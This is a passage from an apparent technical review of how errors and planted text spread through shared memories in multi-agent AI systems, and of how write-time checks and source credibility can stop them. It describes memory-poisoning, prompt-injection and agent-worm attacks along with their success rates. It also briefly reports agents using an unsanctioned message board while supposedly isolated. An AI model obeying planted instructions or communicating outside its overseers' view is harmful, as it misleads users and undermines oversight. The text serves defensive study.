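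The size of the effect varied. The gap was 0.049 in discussions that branched, where fewer messages followed on from the hostile one. It was only 0.015 when Llama 3.1 replaced GPT-4o mini, even without any cleaning. Wang and colleagues show that contamination can pass through a summary that looks clean, but they don't show how often this happens in working systems or whether a false fact would spread in the same way.

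A simpler precaution is to change how the system records claims, an approach *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tests on invented workplace facts. If the outage log had a separate field marking each claim as "observed" or "guessed", the summarising agent would be less likely to lose the distinction than if the log relied on cautious wording.

### When sharing work corrects errors

Agents also find mistakes by reading each other's work, and answers seem to improve along some chains of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last.

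This fall is weaker evidence that agents correct each other than it looks, because the experiment does not separate the effect of correction from the effect of switching models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer, DeepSeek-V3 the second and Llama 3 the third. Llama's overall average score is identical to the average for third answers. The fall could therefore mean only that Llama makes fewer unsupported claims by this measure, and would have done so without reading the earlier answers.

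Accuracy did not improve either, falling from 78.9% to 76.9% over the three answers. A single agent working alone scored 79.2%. Jamshidi and colleagues found part of the reason by tracking individual claims. Later agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims, but they also deleted or wrongly changed 15.2%, including some that had been true. A single agent that could look up documents reached 79.8%, which suggests that new evidence helped more than another agent's opinion.

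The same counts show how errors can multiply in a shared memory even when agents correct most of what they read, if enough agents read each entry. Between 18% and 25% of the claims survived a handoff unchanged, and another 7.3% got worse. If we count both groups as surviving errors, roughly 30% pass from one agent to the next. With one reader for each answer, R would be about 0.3 and errors would soon die out. If four agents read each answer, behaved in the same way and each wrote an entry, R would be about 1.2 and errors would multiply.

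Studies of how errors spread can also count corrections as new errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one had been given the wrong destination. An automated judge compared each message with the correct facts. If another agent wrote that the booking was for the wrong city, the judge could count that warning as a further error. Any measurement that counts false claims without checking whether the writer believes them will overstate how far the error spread, especially in the teams that are best at catching mistakes.

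The evidence suggests that an agent tends to correct another's mistake, rather than spread it, when it has evidence of its own. Kim and colleagues found that teams gained most on financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while another read the news, and an orchestrator compared the results. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents in relative terms, and checking removed 31.4% of factual errors, more than on any other set of tasks. Disagreements are easier to notice when the results are structured numbers.

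A mistake tends to spread when each step depends on the one before and the agent reading it has nothing to check it against. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Much of that loss came from communication, because messages used up part of a fixed budget and left less for planning. The result is therefore a reason to use one agent for such tasks, but only weak evidence about how errors spread.

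Correcting a mistake later also leaves more work to undo. Xie and colleagues introduced a correction at different points in a software project and counted the rounds of contaminated work that had piled up by then. The count was 1.0 at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. The count was bound to rise over time, so the increase does not show that agents became harder to correct.

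### Entry 1, counted

The release, network and repair agents read entry 1 in the outage log, and all three relied on it, so a was 1. The release and network agents wrote entries based on it, while the repair agent acted on it, so w was ⅔. That gives R = 3 × 1 × ⅔ = 2.

The error stopped doubling because the team had only four agents, and all of them had soon contributed. The log ended with only three wrong entries, but by then every agent had been misled and the repair agent had already undone the release.

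Small changes that don't require a more capable model would have lowered R. If the network agent had written up the rejected certificate before reading the log, two readers would have relied on entry 1 but only one would have written an entry derived from it, so R would have been 1. If entry 1 had also included "the database is full; I have not checked why", the release agent might have looked for other causes, and R could have fallen to zero.

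The count starts again with the summary written afterwards, which has a much larger r. Suppose "Checkout failure after a release: undo the release" stays in the store and four agents read it in each of the next five incidents, giving it 20 readers. Even if only one in five relies on it and half of those write something based on it, R is again 2. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a summary written months earlier can override fresh evidence because the software retrieves it more readily. This summary would match almost any report of a failing checkout.

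The team had the evidence it needed to stop the mistake from spreading. Checkout kept failing after the rollback, which was the clearest evidence so far that entry 1 was wrong, but the summary didn't mention the continued failures.

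## How does planted text spread through a shared memory?

Entry 1 was not designed to mislead, but an attacker can plant text in a shared memory and word it so that the software retrieves it often and readers believe it. The attacker can also include a request that readers repeat the text.

Planted text can also contain an order, like the one in a customer's error report to switch off fraud checks. If the agent that reads the report obeys at once, the prompt injection affects only that agent. If the agent saves the order in the log or in the note for future incidents, the attack becomes memory poisoning, because the entry can mislead agents that retrieve it later without having seen the report. If the text also gets those agents to copy it into other notes and messages, it can spread to stores that the attacker could not reach.

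### Ways into the store

Planted text can reach the shared memory by four routes:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Example from the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A file, email or web page that an agent will read | The customer's error report |
| Tool result | Control over something a tool returns | A false status page for the payment provider |
| Ordinary request | An account like any other user's | Questions to the shop's help agent that leave false records in a common memory |
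| Compromised agent | Control of an agent that may write to the store | The release agent logs a finding it never made |

Designers cannot close these routes without making agents less useful. *SMSR* (2026) points out that agents become more useful by saving what they learn from their work, and an attacker's text enters through the same step. If one store serves many users, one user's session can affect everyone else's answers. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve more aggressively were easier to exploit.

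A planted entry affects a later task only if it is written, stored, retrieved and acted on. These are the first four of the six phases that Lin and colleagues identify in the life of an entry; the other two are sharing it and deleting it or rolling it back. A study that measures only one phase can therefore report a much higher success rate than a study that measures the whole sequence. InjecMEM, an attack that needs a single interaction with the agent, had the intended effect in 76.6% of the cases where the software retrieved the planted entry, but it achieved both retrieval and the intended effect in only 35.6% of cases overall.

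### Text that agents copy to each other

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) put malicious text in an email, PDF or web page that the first agent in a chain would read. They tested the text with and without an instruction for each agent to pass it on. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

When agents saw only messages from the agents before them, planted text that didn't copy itself rarely compromised more than two agents, while self-copying text spread further. Copying mattered less when every agent saw the full message history. On GPT-4o, the self-copying version succeeded about 14% more often in most kinds of attack, but it did worse at stealing data in larger teams, probably because repeating the text gave each agent extra work. A shared log resembles the full history because it already delivers the text to every reader, so self-copying helps an attacker most when the text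 has to cross from one store or team to another.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent compromised at the start. Each agent had its own memory, and the software retrieved three memories at a time, chosen by importance, relevance and how recently the agent had used them. If the planted text was worded to get a high importance score, it reached everyone within about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 in a town of 50. Without that wording, the number of compromised agents soon fell to zero. The request to copy the text was the same in both cases, so its spread depended on whether the software retrieved it.

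In these tests, the stronger model, GPT-4o, was no safer than GPT-3.5. It recognised the attack more often, but once compromised it copied the planted text and carried out the orders more accurately. GPT-3.5 often did nothing or garbled the text.

Researchers call an attack a worm if it spreads without human help. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) traces the idea from the Morris worm of 1988, which exploited specific software faults, to Morris II, in which email assistants forward a malicious message to each other. Programmers can fix a software fault, but an agent worm exploits the ability to follow instructions, which agents need to be useful. Agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses, and 12 of the 15 academic trading systems the paper reviews use models from the GPT-4 family.

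Morris II and Prompt Infection did not persist from one session to the next. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) demonstrates a worm that does, because agents on several platforms store it in files. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes why files spread worms effectively. Some agent software loads certain files into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, so the model treats their contents as authoritative. A file also stays almost unchanged after many transfers, whereas an agent that retypes a message may garble it.

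### Poisoning a memory through ordinary requests

According to Lin and colleagues, the 2024 attack AgentPoison succeeded at least 80% of the time, although fewer than 0.1% of the stored entries were malicious. But the attacker had to insert those entries directly, and they took effect only when a later request contained a particular trigger.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory serves all users, and sends requests that lead the agent to write records falsely connecting two things, such as one patient's number and another patient's data. When somebody later asks about the first patient, the software retrieves these records as examples, and the agent looks up the wrong person. The agent writes the false records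 itself, so a check on who wrote them would find nothing unusual.

Dong and colleagues tested medical, shopping and question-answering agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim produced the intended wrong reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% for swapping patients to 99% for swapping products with GPT-4o.

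The medical agent's memory started with four records, and the other agents' memories started empty. Ordinary users then added 30 to 50 requests during the attack, but none concerned the victim. An attacker's record about a patient therefore did not compete with any genuine record about that patient.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient attack with six genuine records already in the memory, two of them about the victim. The success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The likely reason is that the genuine records resembled the new request more closely, so the software retrieved them instead or the agent followed their example.

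This retest doesn't show that a few genuine records make a memory safe. Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients and usually made two attack requests, whereas Dong and colleagues made 15 for each patient pair. The two studies also mostly used different methods to compare requests with stored records. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of unrelated genuine requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for swapping patients, but only from 96% to 89% for swapping medicines, and it hardly changed for products. The number of genuine records seems to matter less than whether the software retrieves them instead of the planted ones.

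### One planted text in five memory systems

In the most detailed test of newer models, *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) appended a planted text once to a tool result, then had the agent continue with many ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat. The agent began each task with a fresh context window, so the text could affect later tasks only through memory.

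The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with five widely different memory systems. Yang and colleagues also had a second model tune the text for each memory system, using the results of trial runs. In a separate experiment, they filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas. All figures are percentages:

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attack | The same, with tuned text | The same, in the well-filled memory |
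|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 44 | 5 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 46 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 21 | 3 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 30 | 5 |

Four of the systems almost always stored the text, so most of the difference between them arose later. Graphiti, for example, could store the text word for word but return only short facts about how things are related, which might omit it. Even when the software retrieved the text, the agent carried out the attack less than a quarter of the time unless Yang and colleagues had tuned it.

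A well-filled memory helped, as it had in the patient experiment. Mixing the tasks accounts for part of the drop in the last column, but filling the memory with earlier conversations reduced the rate further in every system. In Letta, the software retrieved the planted text in 56% of later mixed tasks without those conversations and in 8% with them.

An attack that rarely succeeds on any one task can still be much more likely to succeed at least once in a run. With Memora, the agent carried out the attack in only 5% of later tasks in the well-filled memory, but it did so at least once in 45% of runs. A single success may be enough if the planted text is an order to send money to the wrong account.

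The text also multiplied within the store, because after an agent acted on it, the memory system could save a record of that action as a new entry. Such copies were involved in 18% to 40% of the later tasks in which the software retrieved planted text, depending on the system. With tuned text, the range was 37% to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating an instruction across several entries makes it look like an established rule, just as entry 2 made entry 1 look independently confirmed.

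Tuned text was more effective in later tasks than in the task where the agent first read it. With Letta, for instance, the agent carried out the attack in 26% of first tasks and 46% of later ones. A developer who watched only the agent's immediate response would underestimate the danger.

These experiments used one agent at a time, but an agent that starts with only the store is in much the same position as another agent reading a shared memory. Text tuned for GPT-5.6-Luna also worked on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. None of these four models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the results don't show how well the strongest models would resist.

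### Assumptions behind the success rates

Lin and colleagues warn against comparing the rates of different attacks, because the studies count different things. The studies also make different assumptions about the attacker. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises those that give the attacker direct access to the memory or to a user's account. It also describes an attack that works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication software would prevent.

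Another common assumption, that the memory keeps everything, is false for many systems, which use a language model to select what is worth saving. *MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks fail against this selection. Mem0 works this way, which may be why it stored the planted text in only 61% of runs. But *MemPoison* also presents an attack designed to pass the selection, and tuning raised the figure for Mem0 to 77%.

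Other assumptions make attacks look weaker than they would be in practice. Yang and colleagues planted each text only once, while a real attacker can send many emails or edit many pages. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 succeeded. Repeated attempts on the same agent are probably not independent, but an attacker who varies the wording may find one that works.

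### Terrarium, a blackboard built for attacks

Most of these studies concern a single agent's memory. In *Terrarium*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) returned to the blackboard design to study attacks on a team. Agents in their testbed communicate only through blackboards, where they can add messages but cannot change old ones. The experimenters decide which agents can use each board and can read or alter everything on it.

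In the main experiments, ten agents running on GPT-4.1-mini scheduled meetings. Each agent knew its own user's preferences. The team's score measured how well the whole schedule suited everybody, on a scale from the worst possible schedule to the best. Without an attack, the team scored 81.8.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| One hostile agent on the team | Score of 81.7 |
| False messages planted once | Score of 80.8 |
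| False messages planted three times | Score of 79.1 |
| Asking an agent for another's private information | Agent disclosed it with 100% accuracy |
| Overfilling the agents' context windows | Calls to the model failed in all 30 runs |

The false messages lowered the score by less than it normally varies between runs. Nakamura and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, although elsewhere they write that one hostile agent is enough to misalign the whole system. Each agent knew its own user's preferences and could check false messages against them, which may have limited the damage.

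A team score is a poor measure of a targeted attack, because a hostile agent can move one meeting to a time that suits it while the rest of the schedule remains good. Nakamura and colleagues point out that agents usually assume the other agents are working towards the common goal, and that many actions that look reasonable could also serve a hidden goal.

The other two attacks succeeded every time. The agent disclosed the private information even though it had standing instructions not to reveal anything about other agents. The overfilling attack worked whether or not the agents believed the text, because the text only had to take up space. It also used a fraction of the computation that the scheduling task needed. A team can therefore resist false claims fairly well and still leak private information or stop working.

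### Attempts and incidents outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant entries in the memories of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. The companies hid most of these prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminal groups. Ready-made tools for planting such entries are freely available.

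These were real attempts, but the count does not show how many worked. Microsoft reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviour people had reported in its own assistant. The harms it describes, such as a business ruined by biased investment advice, are hypothetical. The attempts targeted individual users' assistants, and the same entry in a memory shared by a whole company could influence many more decisions.

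Other well-known cases are demonstrations by security researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, including through a poisoned memory. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration in which malicious instructions persisted across sessions in the memory of Google's Gemini assistant. Such demonstrations show that products people use can be attacked, but not that anyone has suffered a loss.

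A course of action can also spread among agents without an outside attacker. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board when they were supposed to be isolated.

### What an attacker changes for a blackboard system

An attacker can write entries that fit together, which undermines Lesser and Corkill's argument that errors would die out. They expected this because wrong results seldom fit together into larger ones. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that leaves several records in an agent's memory. Each record looks harmless and they mislead the agent only in combination, so a reviewer who examines one entry at a time will find nothing wrong.

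An attacker who controls a web page or a tool result can alter the evidence itself, whereas nobody could alter the recording in Hearsay-II. If the payment provider's status page is false, all four agents in the outage can check it separately and reach the same wrong conclusion, so their agreement is no more reliable than the page.

The vehicle-tracking network could give less weight to a node with bad sensors, which worked when the fault was lasting. *SuperLocalMemory* describes an agent that contributes honestly for a long time and starts writing false entries once it has earned trust. A system that judges contributors by their past accuracy would give those entries more weight than a newcomer's true ones.

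When a language model agent obeys planted text, it becomes another unreliable contributor, but its entries still carry the name of an agent that had been reliable. The number of unreliable contributors can therefore grow during the task. A classical module's program stayed the same, so its designers could measure how often it erred and plan for that.

Those measurements were averages over errors that the modules of Hearsay-II made by chance, so a rare combination of errors that defeated the system remained rare. An attacker can search for that combination and use it every time. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, this kind of tuning tripled the success rate against Letta.

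## Can bad entries be stopped before they are stored?

A write check tests each proposed entry before it is stored in the shared memory, so the entries it rejects cannot mislead agents later. LbMAS's critic and cleaner, by contrast, deal with messages already on the board. The checks in this section judge an entry by its content, regardless of who wrote it.

Few memory systems check entries before storing them. Ding and colleagues call this check "the missing gate" and find that most work on validation relies on filtering what agents retrieve. There is some evidence that filtering before storage works better. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the two approaches on pharmacology facts that the model could not have learned in training. Accuracy was 96.6% when entries were filtered before storage and 80.2% when they were filtered at retrieval.

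### Why a useful entry can be false

Memory software often scores new material for relevance, novelty or recency, mainly to save space. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) explains why such scores cannot catch a false fact. Suppose a document says Alice graduated in 2012, but the model records 2015. The true and false versions are about the same subject, equally novel and equally recent, so they get the same scores.

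In the outage, the filter might even rate the false version higher, because "The connection limit fell at 13:50" looks more useful to somebody investigating a full database than "the connection limit did not change". To tell which is true, the software has to compare each one with the evidence.

### How ConsistencyGate scores an entry

ConsistencyGate makes this comparison in four steps:

1. A language model extracts a candidate entry m from a source context c, such as a conversation, a document or a tool result.
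2. The gate gives a model both texts and requests a number for how strongly c supports m. A score of 0 means no support or a contradiction, 0.5 means partial or ambiguous support, and 1 means full and direct support. The prompt forbids outside knowledge.
3. The gate repeats this K times and averages the scores: p̂ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K.
4. It stores the entry if p̂ is at least τ. Zhang and Li recommend K = 5 and τ = 0.7.

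Suppose the source for entry 1 is the database agent's query results plus the time of the release. Scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 would average 0.56, so the gate would refuse the entry. An entry that read "The database has no free connections" would score close to 1 and pass.

Zhang and Li also tried a threshold that rises as the memory fills up. On their synthetic test with the Qwen2.5 model, 5.9% of stored entries were false with the rising threshold, compared with 1.2% with the fixed one. A rising threshold is most lenient at the start, when a false entry has the longest time to spread.

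Producing five scores takes 264 to 363 milliseconds per entry, depending on the model. A faster version prompts the model for a single yes or no and uses the probability it gives to "yes", which takes 23 to 28 milliseconds. This version did at least as well as the five scores on short synthetic texts but let more false entries through on real conversations.

### What the gate stored and refused

Zhang and Li tested the gate on three sets of candidate entries, half of them deliberately false. They then had an agent answer questions using the resulting memory. The F1 score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

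| Test | F1, storing everything | F1, with the gate | Stored entries that were false, with the gate (%) | True entries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemContam (synthetic texts) | 0.474 | 0.840 | 1.2 | 0 |
| LoCoMo-Contam (long conversations) | 0.227 | 0.230 | 34.1 | 42 |
| MSC-Contam (shorter conversations) | 0.338 | 0.356 | 36.7 | 7 |

The first row is close to a best case, as Zhang and Li acknowledge. The test used only five short source texts. A model from the same family generated and checked the false facts, and some of those facts ended with the words "which is incorrect".

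F1 could hardly change in the other two tests, because the experimenters had put the true facts into the memory beforehand, bypassing the gate. The last two columns are more informative and suggest that the gate admitted about 30% of the false entries from long conversations and 54% of those from shorter ones. It also admitted a smaller share of the true entries from long conversations than from shorter ones.

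In the outage, each wrong entry led to two more on average (R = 2), so a write check would have to stop more than half of wrong entries for the error to die out. Stopping 70%, as in the long conversations, would reduce R to 0.6, but stopping 46%, as in the shorter ones, would reduce it only to about 1.1.

A better checker can block more false entries and fewer true ones. With Llama 3.3 70B as the checker, the gate blocked about 84% of the false entries from long conversations and 32% of the true ones.

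Many of the gate's mistakes came from indirect evidence. It gave the true entry "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" a score of 0 because the supporting passage was a longer sentence about something else. It admitted a false entry about Jon and Gina attending a dance class together because the memory already mentioned Gina's dance class.

In these conversation tests, the gate checked whether the memory itself supported each new entry. This worked because the memory already held the true facts. If the outage team checked new entries against its log, the gate would probably reject the correction "the release did not cause the shortage" because it conflicts with entries 1 and 2. A write check therefore needs access to the original evidence.

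### What it costs to refuse true entries

The balance between the two kinds of mistake depends on how many candidate entries are false. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined entries that memory software had written from long conversations. Of the 391 entries they could label, 78 (about a fifth) had no adequate support in the conversation.

If 200 of 1,000 candidate entries were false and the gate performed as it did on long conversations, it would block 140 of the false entries but also reject 336 of the 800 true ones. If only 50 were false, it would block 35 of them and reject 399 of the 950 true ones.

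Refusing a true entry can do as much damage as storing a distorted one. Liu and Zhao gave a model the correct entry, a distorted version or nothing, then asked it questions that depended on the entry. Compared with the correct entry, the distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and having no entry raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. In practice, a missing entry may be easier to recover from, because an agent that finds nothing can look again, while one that finds a distorted entry has no reason to.

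The checkers that Liu and Zhao tested admitted too many unsupported entries, the opposite mistake from ConsistencyGate on long conversations. Across three models and three checking methods, they kept 84% to 97% of the supported entries but also 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones.

The unsupported entries were hard to catch because their parts were often true. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and had a supportive circle of friends. In the stored entry, Brown was already building the academy with their support. Entry 1 likewise combines a real release with a real shortage.

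Checking each claim separately can miss the false connection. In a controlled test, the Qwen model caught 16.5% of unsupported relations when it checked claims one by one, compared with 60.8% when it judged each entry as a whole. More detailed checking could also keep out supported entries. When Liu and Zhao had the models verify four extra true details before admitting a supported entry, the share admitted fell from 93% to 3% with Gemma and from 97% to 36% with Llama, though it hardly changed with Qwen.

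A system can store part of an entry instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) first checks the whole entry against the conversation. If the entry fails, the system splits it into single facts, keeps those that the conversation supports, and has a model correct or discard the rest. For entry 1, it could keep "the database has no free connections" and drop the claim about the release.

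Hearsay-II avoided part of the problem by keeping doubtful hypotheses with low ratings. ConsistencyGate calculates what amounts to a credibility rating, uses it only to accept or reject the entry, and then discards the rating. It stores an entry that scored 0.71 in the same form as one that scored 1, and rejects an entry that scored 0.69.

### Checks between agents

A team can also check work each time it passes from one agent to the next. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested this on a chain of four agents called the planner, executor, specialist and validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini with separate instructions and contexts. Wang planted false facts, preferences or instructions in the planner only, then ran the chain 100 times under each of three conditions:

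| Check at each boundary | Final output contaminated (%) | At least one agent contaminated (%) | All four contaminated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 78 | 39 |
| Validation against reference outputs | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Adaptive check | 4 | 60 | 0 |

Without a check, the share of runs with contaminated output rose from 40% at the planner to 47% and 72% at the next two agents and 75% at the validator. Calling the last agent a validator and giving it its own instructions did not stop the contamination.

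Validation at the boundaries kept the final output clean in every run, but it relied on reference outputs produced before Wang planted anything. Wang calls this an upper bound on what such a check could achieve. An outage team has no clean copy of the right diagnosis to compare with entry 1. The adaptive check, which looks for anomalies and adjusts its thresholds as it goes, did almost as well. But in a separate test on a single agent, contamination fell from 75% to only 25% with reference validation and 23% with the adaptive check.

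*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) checks a memory entry when an agent writes it, again when the entry moves from the agent's private memory to the shared one, and again before another agent reuses it. Agents can therefore keep rough private notes, because only notes that others will read go through the second check. Phrases such as "verified" and "high confidence" raise an entry's risk score, since an agent or attacker can write them without having verified anything.

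### Comparing entries with each other

Some planted entries look harmless until a particular request makes them relevant. For example, "Always prioritise urgent-looking emails" is reasonable advice until an urgent-looking fraudulent email arrives. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks entries when an agent retrieves them rather than when they are stored, because their effect on the task is visible at that point.

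A-MemGuard retrieves several entries, four by default, has the model reason about the request from each one separately, and discards entries whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. It saves the rejected reasoning as "lessons" and compares the agent's later plans with them before the agent acts.

In tests on a medical-records agent, 100% of attacks changed the final result without A-MemGuard, and between 6% and 36% did with it, depending on the model and retrieval method. The paper's headline reduction of over 95% is for an earlier stage, the retrieval of planted entries. On general-knowledge questions, the attack success rate at the end of the task fell less, from 28–54% to 18–43%. The effect on accuracy in ordinary tasks ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 14. In a small test with a team of agents, the defence raised task success from 80% to 95%.

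A-MemGuard assumes that most stored entries are sound. Suppose the network agent had recorded the rejected certificate in a separate entry, and a later agent retrieved it together with entries 1 to 3. Three lines of reasoning would point to the database and one to the certificate. A-MemGuard could then discard the correct entry and save its reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

An attacker can produce such a majority deliberately. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the store with forged entries that agree with each other until they become the consensus. Even without a false majority, the method can flag too many harmless entries. When *MAFIA* (2026) tested the published code on patient records, it flagged 72% to 81% of the planted entries retrieved but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones.

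*MEMSAD* (2026) checks for unusual entries before they are stored. The check takes about 2 milliseconds per entry and avoids the extra work that A-MemGuard does on every request. It has a similar weakness, though, because an attacker can make a forgery look ordinary or plant so many that they become the norm, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

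ConsistencyGate's repeated scoring reduces errors from a model whose scores vary randomly, but not from one that is consistently wrong. If every score contains the same bias b and random noise with variance σ², averaging K scores reduces the variance to σ²/K but leaves b unchanged. In the synthetic test, going from one score to ten reduced the share of false entries in the store only from 6.9% to 5.6% with Qwen, and not at all with Llama 3.3.

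A second check adds less protection if it misses many of the same attacks as the first. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tried 360 poisoning attacks on a memory for a single user. Planted entries influenced 60% of the answers without a check, 15% when a language model screened entries before storage, 18% when it screened them at retrieval, and 11% when it did both. If the screens had failed independently, the last figure would have been about 4%, so attacks that got past one were more likely to get past the other.

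A checker can also be misled by the material it shares with the writer. Wang had models review their own answers in the same contaminated context. The review made no difference with GPT-4o-mini and reduced contamination from 100% to 55% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4, contamination rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of only two runs out of 20.

Reviewing answers in a fresh context worked more reliably, reducing contamination on all eight models Wang tried, by a median of 36.5%. External validation left at most 10% of answers contaminated on seven of the eight models. Wang notes that fresh-context review is weaker against planted preferences than against false facts, because a model can check a claim about Paris against what it already knows but has nothing to check "always recommend Python" against.

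Even an unbiased checker with a clean context can only establish that an entry matches its source. An entry copied from a false status page would deserve a score of 1 from ConsistencyGate because it matches the page. The page could also include an instruction for the checker to approve the entry.

A memory can be misleading even when every entry in it is true. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) changed agents' later decisions by selecting which genuine experiences the memory kept, or just by changing the order in which the agent combined them. If the outage team's store held only incidents where rolling back a release had worked, each entry would pass a write check, but together they would make a rollback look like the right fix for every outage.

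Finally, checking an entry when it is written cannot catch a fact that later goes out of date. *MemGuard* (2026), which is separate from A-MemGuard, stores the results of its checks with each entry and uses them later to give risky entries less weight and retire outdated or conflicting ones. It outperformed the best competing memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. A comparison with a version that checked entries only once suggested that most of the gain came from this later maintenance. In the outage log, this would mean recording when the database agent counted the connections, so that an agent reading the entry at 15:00 would know to count them again.

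## Can a system tell which contributors to believe?

ConsistencyGate gives a sentence the same score whether a careful agent or a hostile one wrote it. A system can also consider who wrote the sentence. Source credibility is how much the system should believe a contributor, judged separately from any single statement the contributor makes.

A credible source can still make a claim that is probably false. Suppose an agent that is right 80% of the time blames an outage on a fault that causes only 5% of outages. Before the report, the odds in favour of that fault are 1 to 19. The report multiplies them by 4, because the agent is four times as likely to blame the fault when it is the cause (80%) as when it is not (20%). The new odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

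An agent can also be credible on one subject and not on another. In the outage, the database agent could count connections accurately but could not see the certificate, so its count was more credible than its diagnosis.

### Calibrating each module

Hearsay-II's ad hoc rules for combining ratings gave no assurance that an 80 from one module meant the same as an 80 from another. HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", took a more formal approach. The research company Bolt Beranek and Newman built it for the same DARPA project, to answer spoken questions about a travel budget. Its designers ran each module on test data, gathered statistics on how its ratings related to the truth, and combined the ratings by Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and independent ratings s₁ to sₙ, the theorem gives

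odds(H | s₁, …, sₙ) = odds(H) × [P(s₁ | H) / P(s₁ | not H)] × … × [P(sₙ | H) / P(sₙ | not H)]

If a module gives a rating of 80 to 40% of correct words and 10% of wrong ones, an 80 from that module multiplies the odds that a word is correct by 4. If it gives 80 to 40% of both, an 80 leaves the odds unchanged. Rating everything highly therefore gives a module no extra influence. Erman and colleagues also say that using the same method for every module made modules easier to add or change.

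HWIM was less accurate than Hearsay-II despite its calibration. Wolf reports in *Voice Technology and BBN* that HWIM understood about half of its test utterances in October 1976, compared with about 90% for Hearsay-II. But HWIM was tested with three speakers and had a more general grammar, so the comparison is weak evidence about which way of combining ratings is better.

Calibration also goes out of date if a contributor's errors change. A language model agent's errors may change after a new prompt, a new version of the model or a planted instruction.

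### What agreement is worth

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If all three say yes and worked independently, each answer multiplies the odds of yes by 4, so the odds are 64 to 1. If the second and third agents copied the first from the shared log, only the first answer counts, and the odds are 4 to 1.

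| How the second and third agents answered | Odds that "yes" is right | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64 to 1 | 98.5 |
| Each had a 50% chance of copying the first | 9 to 1 | 90 |
| Both copied the first | 4 to 1 | 80 |

The log looks the same in all three cases, so a system that counts votes without a record of what each agent had read cannot distinguish a 1.5% chance of error from a 20% chance.

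The size of the majority matters too. If three independent agents split two to one, the majority's answer has only an 80% chance of being right, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the majority's two. A system that records only the winning answer can't distinguish a split vote from a unanimous one.

Simple voting also gives every agent the same weight. Under Bayes' theorem, an agent that is right with probability p multiplies the odds that its claim is true by p/(1 − p). One agent that is right 95% of the time (19 to 1) should therefore outweigh two independent agents that are each right 80% of the time (4 × 4, or 16 to 1). If the two are not independent, their agreement should count for even less.

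### Do language models make the same mistakes?

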